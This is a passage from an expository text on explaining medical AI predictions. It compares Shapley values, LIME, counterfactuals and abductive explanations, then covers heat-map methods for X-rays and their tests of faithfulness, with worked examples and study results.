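None of these sums can show that cough and low oxygen matter only together. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is strongly non-linear even close to the patient, there may be no faithful sum. They suggest measuring how well $g$ fits the variants and showing the reader the result. In the fit above, $g$ gives the patient 0.83 instead of 0.9. Ribeiro and colleagues also consider the method fairly robust to its random sampling, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists the sampling among several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

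LIME is more convincing for catching gross errors. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a dataset in which patients' ID numbers correlated strongly with the diagnosis. A model that relied on the IDs would do well in tests on the same data but fail in use. An explanation that listed the ID number near the top would expose the error. They also used LIME to explain a classifier that distinguished messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy. The explanation showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion but appeared in 22% of the training messages, almost all of them about atheism.

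### Shapley values

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. Applied to a model, his method starts from a baseline, here a patient with no signs, and adds the real patient's signs one at a time, measuring how much each one changes the output. That change can depend on the order in which the signs are added, so the method averages it over all possible orders.

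The three signs can be added in six orders. Fever adds 0.2 in every order. Cough adds 0.6 when it comes after low oxygen and nothing when it comes before. It comes after in three of the six orders, so it adds 0.3 on average. Low oxygen also averages 0.3, for the same reason. The Shapley values are therefore 0.2 for fever, 0.3 for cough and 0.3 for low oxygen. They add up to 0.8, the difference between the patient's 0.9 and the baseline's 0.1.

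The general formula for the value of feature $i$ among $n$ features is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here $S$ runs over every set of features that leaves out $i$, $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$, and $v(S)$ is the output when the program has added only those features. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. For cough, the bracket is 0.6 when $S$ contains only low oxygen (one order in six) or only low oxygen and fever (two orders in six), and 0 otherwise. The sum is again 0.3.

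*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) lists the properties that people find attractive in Shapley values. The values add up to the whole difference being explained. Two features that contribute equally in every combination get equal values, and a feature that never changes the output gets 0. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved that among explanations that give each feature one number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values satisfy a similar list of requirements. Their version, SHAP, is now a standard tool.

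Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME produces Shapley values if it weights the variants in a particular way. For three signs, the full record and the empty one get infinite weight, so $g$ must match the model exactly on both, and the other six variants get equal weight. This helps with computation because the number of orders grows very fast, reaching 3,628,800 for ten features. Software usually estimates the values from a sample of variants.

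The choice of baseline also changes the explanation. Against a patient with no signs, the Shapley values explain why the output is 0.9 instead of 0.1. If the baseline is instead a smoker who always coughs but has no fever and normal oxygen, its output is also 0.1, but cough now gets 0, because both people cough, and low oxygen gets 0.6. The baseline corresponds to Miller's foil. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, find that every method of this kind depends on such choices, and propose a ten-item checklist so that papers report them.

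Even with an agreed baseline, Shapley values are a poor guide to what would happen if a feature changed slightly. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) considers a model that multiplies its inputs together, where the inputs are independent and average zero. Until every input is known, the expected product is zero, so the last input added gets all the credit, and averaging over all orders gives the inputs equal shares. If there are two inputs, 0.1 and 10, the product is 1 and each gets 0.5. But raising the first by 0.1 would double the output, while raising the second by 0.1 would increase it by only 1%.

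### Counterfactuals and sufficient sets

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the output to change. A program usually looks for the smallest such difference, that is, for the record $x'$ closest to the patient's record $x$ that falls on the other side of the threshold:

$$\min_{x'} D(x,x') \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x') < 0.5$$

For our patient, two answers are equally close. If the patient had no cough, or had normal oxygen, the output would be 0.3 and the model would not diagnose pneumonia. Without the fever, the output would be 0.7, so the model would still diagnose pneumonia.

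*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such statements to help people understand an automated decision about them, contest it or get a different one in future. The last aim makes sense for someone refused a loan, who may be able to pay off a debt and apply again. It makes less sense for a patient, because cough medicine might bring the output down to 0.3 without curing the pneumonia. A doctor could instead use the counterfactual to decide what to check again. If the low oxygen reading came from a loose sensor, the diagnosis is in doubt, whereas a faulty thermometer would make no difference to it.

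An abductive explanation is a minimal set of the patient's features that guarantees the model's decision, whatever values the other features take. To find one, a program starts with all the features fixed and tries to let them vary one at a time. Fever can vary, because the output is at least 0.7 with or without it. Cough and low oxygen have to stay fixed, because the output could drop to 0.3 if either varied, so together they form the explanation. This guarantee is the method's main attraction, since LIME offers only a good fit on average. But it takes a lot of computation, because the program has to check that no combination of the other features' values changes the decision, and a large network with many numerical inputs has far too many combinations to try.

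All of these answers are correct. The Shapley values divide up the rise in probability from 0.1 to 0.9, and fever accounts for a quarter of it. The counterfactuals concern the diagnosis, which would have been the same without the fever. From the abductive explanation, a doctor can tell which other patients are certain to get the same diagnosis. If the hospital raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, the Shapley values would stay the same, but removing the fever would now reverse the diagnosis, and only all three signs together would be sufficient for it. A chart of Shapley values therefore doesn't show whether the fever mattered to the diagnosis.

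### Signs that occur together

So far the missing signs were simply absent. In practice, software often averages over other patients instead, and there are two common ways of doing it. Conditional Shapley values average the output over patients who share the features already added. Marginal Shapley values keep those features and fill in the rest from patients in general, whether or not the combination makes sense:

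$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E\big[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\big] \qquad v_{\text{marg}}(S) = E\big[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})\big]$$

Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the features are independent of one another, and signs of disease rarely are.

Suppose that a model uses only oxygen, and outputs 1 if oxygen is low and 0 if it is normal. Suppose also that half of all patients have both low oxygen and a cough, and the other half have neither. The average output over all patients is 0.5. For a patient who has both, if the conditional calculation adds cough first, the average rises to 1, because every patient with a cough also has low oxygen. Cough gets the whole 0.5, and adding oxygen afterwards changes nothing. If oxygen is added first, it gets the whole 0.5 and cough gets nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each gets 0.25, although the model does not use cough.

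In the marginal calculation, learning about the cough changes nothing, because the program still fills in oxygen from patients in general. Cough gets 0 and oxygen gets 0.5, which correctly describes the model. But to get these values, the program had to run the model on people with a cough and normal oxygen, and no such people exist. That does no harm here, but a trained network's training data would contain no such record, so its output could be anything. Two networks that agree on every real patient could therefore get different explanations because they differ on imaginary ones. Hancock and colleagues discarded implausible cases before asking doctors to judge the rest, but the marginal method keeps them.

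In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) trained a simple model to predict how far diabetes would progress in a year, using records of 442 patients with ten features each. The finished model used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement, but conditional Shapley values also gave credit to the other seven features. This could lead an auditor to accuse a model of using a patient's sex when it does not. Sundararajan and Najmi also point out that if a patient shares no exact measurement with anyone else in the data, the first feature added already identifies the patient, so all ten features get the same value.

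One response is that both versions are useful for different purposes. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) recommends marginal values for explaining the model and conditional values for exploring relationships in the data. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that any method, not just Shapley values, has to decide how to divide credit between correlated features. Conditional values might help a researcher looking for possible signs of a disease, who would learn that cough is as informative as oxygen. But someone who asks why the model made its diagnosis wants to know about the model, and for that purpose 0.25 for cough is wrong. A chart labelled SHAP may show either version, because Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional average but then assume that features are independent to make it easier to compute, which turns it into the marginal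 one.

### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists in technology and finance. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the explanations disagreed. The data scientists minded if the methods gave different features as most important, put them in a different order, or differed on whether a feature counted for or against the result. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another. Differences in the numbers alone didn't bother the data scientists, since different methods use different scales.

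The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on models trained with four datasets, none of them medical. One dataset described 4,937 criminal defendants by seven features, and the models predicted who was at high risk of reoffending. The researchers measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is negative if two methods tend to put the features in opposite orders. When the methods explained a neural network's predictions, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative correlations for several defendants. Disagreement was generally worse for text, where every word is a feature.

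The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. For example, a simple model might add 0.1 to its output for each degree of temperature above 37 and 0.005 for each year of age. The patient is 60 with a temperature of 39, and the average patient is 58 with a temperature of 37.5. Some methods report the slope, which is the change in output per unit of each feature, and rank temperature first (0.1 against 0.005). Others multiply the slope by the patient's value, which gives 0.2 for temperature (2 degrees above 37) and 0.3 for age, so age comes first. Shapley values measured from the average patient give 0.15 for temperature and 0.01 for age. All three methods describe the model accurately.

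Users rarely know which question their method answers. When Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, 86% of the responses gave either an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or no way of deciding. Participants who had to choose often picked SHAP. Krishna and colleagues also note earlier findings that someone who wants to hide what a model does can make such explanations misleading.

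*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree, with developers setting how much disagreement to accept. Users would then not have to choose between conflicting explanations, but agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness, because two methods that both wrongly credited cough in the oxygen model would agree perfectly.

### The impossibility theorems

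Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that some of these difficulties remain however carefully the scores are calculated. Their theorems apply to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the features' scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the patient and the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is the sum of simpler models, the model's scores are the sums of theirs. SHAP meets both conditions. The theorems also assume that the model comes from a moderately rich class, which includes functions that can bend up and down, as neural networks can. Under these assumptions, someone who sees only the scores may do no better than random guessing when answering questions about the model's behaviour. In that case, a test that uses the scores to detect a behaviour in 80% of the models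 that have it would also raise a false alarm for 80% of those that do not.

Two models with a single feature, oxygen saturation, show why. The baseline is 98% and the patient is at 90%. Model A outputs 0.1 at the baseline, and its output rises steadily as saturation falls, reaching 0.7 at 90% and continuing upwards. Model B also starts at 0.1, but it climbs to 0.9 at 93%, then drops to 0.7 at 90% and continues downwards. A complete method has to give oxygen a score of 0.6 in both cases, because there is no other feature to share the difference. If the patient's saturation fell a little further, model A's output would rise and model B's would fall, but a doctor could not tell from the score which would happen. Bilodeau and colleagues use linearity to extend this kind of argument to models with many features.

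The theorems require features with many possible values, so that the output can vary nonlinearly, and therefore do not cover our patient with three yes-or-no signs. They also do not cover LIME, which is not complete, as its 0.83 for that patient shows, but this is no evidence that LIME does better. The theorems show that a method can fail, not how often it will, and a model trained on real patients may be smoother than model B. But SHAP was also often close to chance in the researchers' experiments, which makes the theorems harder to dismiss on this ground.

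Bilodeau and colleagues argue that running the model again is still often enough if the user states exactly what he or she wants to know. To learn whether lower saturation would raise the output, a doctor or a program can enter 89%, 88% and 87% and see whether it rises. For the three-sign patient, seven extra runs give the model's output for every other combination of signs.

Defenders of feature attribution make the related point that a method works if it suits the question. Marginal Shapley values correctly show that the oxygen model ignores cough, and a counterfactual correctly shows that removing the fever would not reverse the patient's diagnosis. Moshkovitz and colleagues therefore want researchers to define an explanation by its purpose, such as finding faults or supporting a decision, before inventing ways to produce it. In their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, about 71%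 had used feature attribution, and between them they had used 16 different techniques. More than half had chosen a method because it was easy to use or well documented, and 44% did not know how to check the quality of the result. Yet about three quarters said explanations had helped them at least moderately.

Although a precise question about a model can be answered directly, feature scores help when nobody has thought of the right question. Few people would think to ask whether a model relied on patients' ID numbers, for example, but someone who saw the ID number at the top of a list of scores would investigate. They could then check their suspicion by running the model on altered records. The scores are much less useful for settling why one patient received a diagnosis.

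### Comparing a model's reasons with doctors' reasons

Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, use abductive explanations to test whether models rely on the same findings as doctors. They start from critical symptoms, which are findings or combinations of findings that are enough for a clinician to make a diagnosis. For each patient with a critical combination, a program checks whether the model reaches the right diagnosis, then looks for a set of features that is sufficient for the model's prediction but does not include the combination. If such a set exists, the model did not need the findings a doctor would have relied on, and Sonna and Grastien count the case as misaligned.

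They applied this test to simple classifiers trained on breast tumours and on heart disease. The models made the expected diagnosis in every critical case, but for the breast data even the best model was aligned in only about 14% of cases. For the heart data, the best model was misaligned in fewer than 6% of cases and the neural network was misaligned in about 14%. In a third dataset, on who had sought treatment for mental health problems, two of the models most often relied on whether the person was a US citizen.

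A model fails this test if it has two independent sufficient reasons for a diagnosis, even if one of them is the doctor's. Doctors themselves often have more than one good reason. Sonna and Grastien therefore also suggest a weaker standard, which requires only one explanation to contain the critical combination.

A bigger weakness is that no clinician supplied the critical symptoms. The researchers extracted them from the training data by looking for combinations that occurred only in patients with a positive diagnosis, and they seem to have counted benign tumours as positive. They report 357 positive cases among the 569 breast tumours, but the documentation for scikit-learn's *load_breast_cancer*, a common copy of the same data, lists 357 tumours as benign and 212 as malignant. The critical rule for cancer also requires cell nuclei with few indentations in their outline. One would expect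 that of a harmless tumour, and an oncologist who read the rule would probably have noticed. The heart data may have the same problem, since the paper counts 165 positive cases and a widely shared copy of the data codes 165 healthy patients as if they had the disease. If the labels are reversed, the program correctly identified what was sufficient for each model's output, but that output meant the patient did not have the disease.

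## Heat maps on medical images

Explanations of image classifiers usually take the form of heat maps, because a single pixel of an X-ray means nothing to a doctor, unlike a named feature in a patient's record. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review written for radiologists, describes them as the most widely used kind of explanation in radiology. Methods that use gradients produce heat maps much faster than LIME, because they work from the network's weights instead of running the network on hundreds of altered images.

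### Gradient maps

A gradient is the rate at which a score changes when one number changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, calculated it for every pixel of a photograph. If $S$ is the network's score for pneumonia and $x_{ij}$ is the brightness of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, their map is

$$M_{ij} = \left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}}\right|$$

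One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all the pixels. Training uses the same procedure to calculate how to adjust the weights. To make a heat map, the program keeps the weights fixed and calculates how small changes to each pixel would affect the network's output.

The earlier patch of two pixels has weights −1 and 2 and a constant of −0.5. When the pixels are 0.2 and 0.9, the result is 1.1. Brightening the first pixel by 0.01 lowers the result by 0.01, and brightening the second by the same amount raises it by 0.02. The gradients are therefore −1 and 2, and the map shows their sizes, 1 and 2. If we swap the pixels, the sum is −1.0, which the network replaces with 0. Small changes to either pixel leave the result at 0, so the map is blank, even though the arrangement of these two pixels is the whole reason for the result.

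A gradient map shows where a slight change to the image would alter the score, not what produced the score. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes the bright pixels as the ones the network is "looking at", a phrase readers could easily overinterpret. It also warns that these maps tend to be noisy.

A later method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline image, such as a black one, and changes it gradually into the patient's X-ray. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change to get the pixel's score. Like Shapley values, the scores add up to the difference in output between the two images and depend on the baseline.

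### Grad-CAM

The later layers of an image network produce feature maps, small grids that record how strongly a learned pattern is present in each part of the image. The DenseNet-121 used in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) turns an X-ray of 320 by 320 pixels into 1,024 feature maps of 10 by 10 cells. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method of the same name that combines such maps into one picture.

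The program first calculates the gradient of the disease's score with respect to every cell of every feature map. It averages the gradients over each feature map, which gives one weight per map. Then it multiplies each map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and sets negative totals to zero:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \qquad L = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

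Here $A^k$ is feature map number $k$, $Z$ is its number of cells and $\alpha_k$ is its weight. Finally, the program enlarges the grid $L$ to the size of the X-ray and colours it in.

Suppose there are only two feature maps, each with four cells, and their weights are 0.5 and −0.3. Then

$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} - 0.3\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&-0.6\end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

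The finished heat map has one bright patch, at the top left. The pattern at the bottom right no longer appears, although it counted against the diagnosis more strongly than the top-left pattern counted for it.

For DenseNet-121, we can tell exactly what clipping removes. This network calculates a disease's score by averaging each feature map, multiplying the averages by weights and adding a constant. As Chapagai and colleagues point out, the map before clipping therefore shows how much each part of the image contributes to the score. In the example, the four cells add up to −0.1, so on balance the image lowered the score. Another patient with 0.5 at the top left and 0 at the bottom right would have a score 0.6 higher but the same clipped map.

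Selvaraju and colleagues removed the negative numbers because they were working with photographs that might contain both a cat and a dog. A region that lowers the score for "cat" probably shows the dog, and leaving it in made the maps worse at locating the cat. In a diagnosis, though, evidence against a disease is part of the explanation, as with the normal-sized heart of the 74-year-old with suspected heart failure. Selvaraju and colleagues also describe a version that reverses the signs of the gradients. In the example, it would leave only the bottom-right cell, with a value of 0.6. A doctor would need both maps to see the evidence for and against the disease.

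Enlarging the heat map can also mislead. In a 10 by 10 grid, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, a tenth of the film's width. The smooth contours on the screen come from blending neighbouring cells, so they do not trace the edge of anything in the lung.

### What the colours leave out

A heat map shows where a network detected something, but it can't show what the network detected or why that matters. In a pneumothorax, air collects between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung partly collapses. A bright patch at the side of the chest might mean that the network detected the edge of the collapsed lung, or the tube that doctors inserted to drain the air. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* reports that pneumothorax classifiers have relied on such tubes. A classifier that relies on the tube finds only patients whom doctors have already treated.

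A radiologist explaining a diagnosis of collapsed lung would say that the edge of the lung has come away from the chest wall and that the normal lung markings are missing beyond it. A heat map can colour the empty region, but the colour does not convey that anything is missing. An ordinary heat map for pneumonia also does not explain why the network chose pneumonia over heart failure, because it concerns only the pneumonia score, not the difference between the two scores.

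Selvaraju and colleagues give an example where knowing the location was still very useful. They trained a classifier to distinguish doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hair, and the researchers suspected that the classifier was using sex as a shortcut. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the total number of pictures the same, and retrained the classifier, its accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. The researchers had to interpret the map to identify sex as the problem, and they needed the retraining to test that interpretation.

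### Randomising the weights

Before relying on a map, we should check that it depends on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same cannot explain what the trained network learned. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels, and their maps should also differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

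Randomizing the network's weights changed the gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps, as it should. But Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative gradients at each layer, produced almost the same picture even when every weight was random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together to get finer detail. Guided Backpropagation's pictures closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in any image without any training. On an X-ray, such a program would trace the ribs and the heart, and the result would look convincingly anatomical.

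Guided Grad-CAM, one of the methods that failed, had done well in earlier tests of whether people could read its maps. Selvaraju and colleagues asked 43 online workers which of two objects a map referred to, and the workers were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with Guided Backpropagation. From the same kind of map, 54 workers could also tell which of two networks was more accurate.

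Randomising the network's top layers scrambled which pixels Integrated Gradients marked as counting for the output and which against, but the outline of a bird in the test photograph stayed visible. The method multiplies the gradients by the brightness of the image, so some of the image shows through whatever the gradients are. A person comparing the maps from before and after the randomising could easily miss the difference.

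Passing the test is a minimum requirement. It shows that the map depends on what the network learned, but the map could still highlight the wrong places.

### Hiding the highlighted regions

The test of deleting the highest-ranked words has a counterpart for images. A program hides parts of the image one after another, starting with the most highlighted, and records how quickly the network's output falls. The usual summary is the area under the resulting curve, and a lower number is better. An insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the most highlighted parts first, so a higher number is better. Both results are compared with those from hiding or restoring parts in random order.

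Selvaraju and colleagues used a related test. They covered one patch of a photograph at a time and compared the changes in the score with the Grad-CAM map. Over 2,510 photographs, the average rank correlation was 0.25. They took this as evidence of faithfulness because Guided Backpropagation scored only 0.17, but 0.25 is still a weak correlation. Guided Grad-CAM scored 0.26 but failed the randomisation test, so success on one test is not enough to establish that a method is faithful.

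The hiding test also has a weakness of its own, because the program has to put something where the hidden region was. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, examined this with a classifier that sorted breast MRI scans into those with no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. Their data consisted of 1,022 scans of single breasts, 116 of which they kept for testing. The classifier was a transformer, a type of network that splits an image into patches and links them with attention weights, as many language models do with words. They compared seven kinds of heat map and hid the patches in four ways. For the two best methods, the areas under the deletion curve were as follows:

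| What replaced the hidden patches | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| The darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| Nothing (the network skipped the patches) | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

With black patches, the best maps seemed hardly better than chance. The patches were far darker than anything in a real scan and probably disrupted the network wherever they appeared, so even hiding random parts of the image made the output fall fast. When the network skipped the patches instead, the same maps were far better than chance. The choice between blacking out patches and skipping them also changed which method came first, though the top two were so close that their order means little.

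Different kinds of map are also hard to compare, because Grad-CAM draws a separate map for each diagnosis, whereas some methods for transformers draw one map for all of them. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three diagnoses, its score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from the 0.512 for random hiding. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage had come from drawing a separate map for each diagnosis.

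The classifier was right in only 57% of test cases, so the ranking of methods may not hold for more accurate classifiers. The effect of black patches is harder to dismiss, since any network can perform poorly on images unlike those it was trained on.

### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

Researchers can also ask radiologists to outline the disease and check whether the map highlights the same place. The simplest measure is the hit rate, the share of cases in which the brightest point of the map lies inside the outline. A stricter measure divides the area shared by the highlighted region and the outline by the total area they cover. If the outline covers 100 squares, the highlighted region covers 150, and 50 squares are in both, the score is 50/200 = 0.25.

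The best-known comparison of this kind is *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022), which tested seven methods on ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart. Three of the methods were tested on three network architectures, and the other four only on DenseNet-121. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others marked the same X-rays as a human benchmark. All seven methods located the findings significantly less accurately than the benchmark radiologists. Grad-CAM with DenseNet-121 was generally the best combination, but its hit rate was 29% lower than theirs on average and 66% lower for lung lesions. It did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes, as one would expect from a coarse grid.

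The network itself can cause poor overlap, so that result does not prove that heat maps are inaccurate, though it is often taken as proof. If a network relies on a marker in the corner of the film, an accurate map will highlight the marker and miss the radiologist's outline completely. If the network relies on the tumour but the map highlights the corner, the overlap will be just as poor, but the map will be wrong. The network and the map can also both be at fault. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison cannot separate these cases.

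In the same study, the classifier ranked an X-ray showing a device such as a pacemaker or tube above one without in 97% of pairs, but the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on a device only 36% of the time. The network may have relied on something else in the image, or it may have recognised the devices and the map highlighted the wrong place. Covering the devices and running the network again would help to show which explanation is right, whereas comparing the map with outlines of the devices would not.

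Good overlap is also ambiguous. A map that always highlighted the middle of the chest would often overlap an enlarged heart, whatever the network had based its decision on.

### Warning of errors at a new hospital

An inexact heat map might still be useful to a hospital if it looked odd when a diagnosis was wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested this idea with DenseNet-121 and a transformer, which they trained on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They then tested both networks on new patients from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding. Between 47% and 66% of the positive decisions were wrong, depending on the network and the place, so a warning would have been valuable.

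The researchers measured how strongly each map was concentrated on the chest. They divided the share of the colour that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied. If the chest takes up 60% of the image and contains 96% of the colour, the result is 1.6. DenseNet-121's Grad-CAM maps typically scored about 1.6, whether the network's decision was right or wrong.

If the measure worked as a warning, correct positive decisions would score higher than wrong ones. For DenseNet-121, a randomly chosen correct decision scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 48% of the time at the NIH, 49% at Stanford and 62% in Hanoi, where 50% is chance. When decisions were scored instead by the network's confidence, measured by how far its output was above the threshold for a positive decision, the figure was between 61% and 69% across both networks and all sites. Adding the map to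 a warning system that already used confidence did not help, and the data rule out an improvement of more than about one percentage point.

In Hanoi, the map made DenseNet-121's warning system worse. At the NIH, among decisions made with similar confidence, those with maps concentrated on the chest had been wrong slightly more often, so the system learned to rate them as less reliable. In Hanoi, such decisions were more often right. Chapagai and colleagues think this reversal came largely from a different mix of findings. Keeping only the half of DenseNet-121's positive decisions in Hanoi with the highest confidence would have cut the share of false alarms from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the best-looking maps would have cut it only to 50%.

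This failure makes sense because a network that wrongly reports pneumonia with high confidence has still picked up a strong signal for pneumonia from something in the image, usually in the chest. Both networks' maps also passed the randomisation test. A heat map can faithfully show what led to a mistaken decision and still look exactly like one for a correct decision.

The measure was crude, however, because a map that highlights the left lung when the disease is in the right one still gets the top score for being on the chest. A radiologist might notice the mismatch at once. Chapagai and colleagues did not show the maps to radiologists, but they compared the brightest point of each map with outlines for 520 findings at Stanford. The hit rate was 58% for DenseNet-121 and 38% for the transformer, compared with 89% for radiologists. On these figures, a radiologist who rejected every diagnosis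 with a misplaced map would reject many correct ones.

### Heat maps for models that answer in words

Vision-language models take an image and a written question and reply in words. Many people illustrate the models' answers with a heat map of attention weights. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested such maps in three ways, using the weights that link the last word of the text to each patch of the image. They compared the maps with boxes that radiologists had drawn on 637 X-rays, using boxes in other places as a control. They measured how much of the attention weight fell inside precise outlines in 643 cases. Finally, they hid each of the 256 patches in turn, recorded how much the answer weakened, and correlated these effects with the heat map.

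For MedGemma, a medical model from Google, the most highlighted patches covered the radiologists' boxes slightly less than they covered boxes moved elsewhere (0.037 against 0.042). No method that the researchers tried on vision-language models put more than 22% of the colour inside the precise outlines. In the hiding test, the correlation was between −0.05 and −0.17 for three versions of MedGemma and −0.12 for Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model, so the highlighted patches mattered slightly less than the rest. On a second set of X-rays, MedGemma's correlations were about +0.06, so the safer conclusion is that its maps had almost nothing to do with what affected its answers.

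LLaVA-RAD, another medical model, had a positive correlation of 0.14, but it gave the same answer 99% of the time without the image. The attention map of such a model shows where it attends in an image that hardly affects its output.

Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that every vision-language model they evaluated failed at least one of the tests, while two ordinary X-ray classifiers with Grad-CAM maps passed all three. Their evidence against attention maps is good, but their evidence for Grad-CAM is weaker than this result suggests. The detailed results for the classifiers come from the outlines and an insertion test, not from hiding patches one by one. The brightest point on DenseNet-121's map fell inside the outline 37.5% of the time, compared with 51% for the best method for MedGemma. In the insertion test, DenseNet-121 scored 0.690, compared with 0.666 for restoring patches at random.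 The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small.

A model can still use the right part of the image when its heat map is useless or missing. CheXagent, a model specialised in chest X-rays, provided no attention weights, so the researchers tested directly, without a heat map, whether it used the area a radiologist had boxed. They hid either that area or another region of the same size. Hiding the boxed area weakened the answer much more on X-rays from Vietnam, but there was no clear difference on X-rays from Spain.

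### How heat maps helped to expose a shortcut

The best example of useful heat maps is the study in which swapping the left and right letters on chest X-rays changed a network's output. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected that the high accuracy of early COVID-19 classifiers came from how others had collected the X-rays. They rebuilt such a dataset, with 408 positive images from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, and 112,120 negative images from a single American hospital. A network that could tell the sources apart would therefore get every label right.

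The loss of performance at other hospitals revealed a problem but not its cause. To find possible causes, the researchers made heat maps with a version of Integrated Gradients that uses many baseline images. Besides the lungs and the letters, the maps highlighted the corners of the film, the diaphragm and the shoulders. The researchers then altered the X-rays to test whether these features affected the predictions. In one pair of films, giving the uninfected patient's X-ray the infected patient's letter multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million, and the opposite swap divided them by about 280. Moving the shoulders on a negative film to its top corners, where they tended to be on positive films, multiplied the odds by about 700. Moving random patches of the same size there almost never had such a large effect.

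DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks to redraw negative X-rays as positive ones and the reverse. The redrawn images had cloudier or clearer lungs, as a doctor would expect, but they also had different letters and borders. Unlike a heat map, they show what changed as well as where. But such networks learn everything that distinguishes the two sets of images, and a classifier might use only some of it, so the researchers ran the classifiers on the redrawn images and found that the output reliably switched.

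A few maps would not have revealed the problems. Janizek told the Allen School (2021), the computer science school at the University of Washington, that a system might seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that the problems became clear only over many. The type of map can also matter. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart, while finer gradient maps of the same classifier also highlighted wires, tubes and lettering.

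Heat maps may not reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting shortcuts. For example, they added a hospital's tag to X-rays of children's hands from one age group, so that networks trained to judge the age of the bones learned to rely on the tag. Gradient-based maps of tagged X-rays highlighted the tag, but maps of untagged X-rays gave no reliable sign that the network had a shortcut. Another planted shortcut, a blurred background, was hard to detect even when the researchers knew about it. The maps also sometimes highlighted a shortcut in networks that did not use it, which is why DeGrave and colleagues needed to swap the letters.

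In the same study, 200 people judged whether dog-breed classifiers were fit for use. Gradient-based maps did not help them detect shortcuts, even when the researchers told them what to look for.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reports a more hopeful result. It measures how much information explanations contain about whether a network relies on a shortcut, and finds a significant amount even when nobody has specified the shortcut in advance. People may be bad at extracting this information by eye, and a program that compared thousands of maps might do better.

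## Systems built to state their reasons

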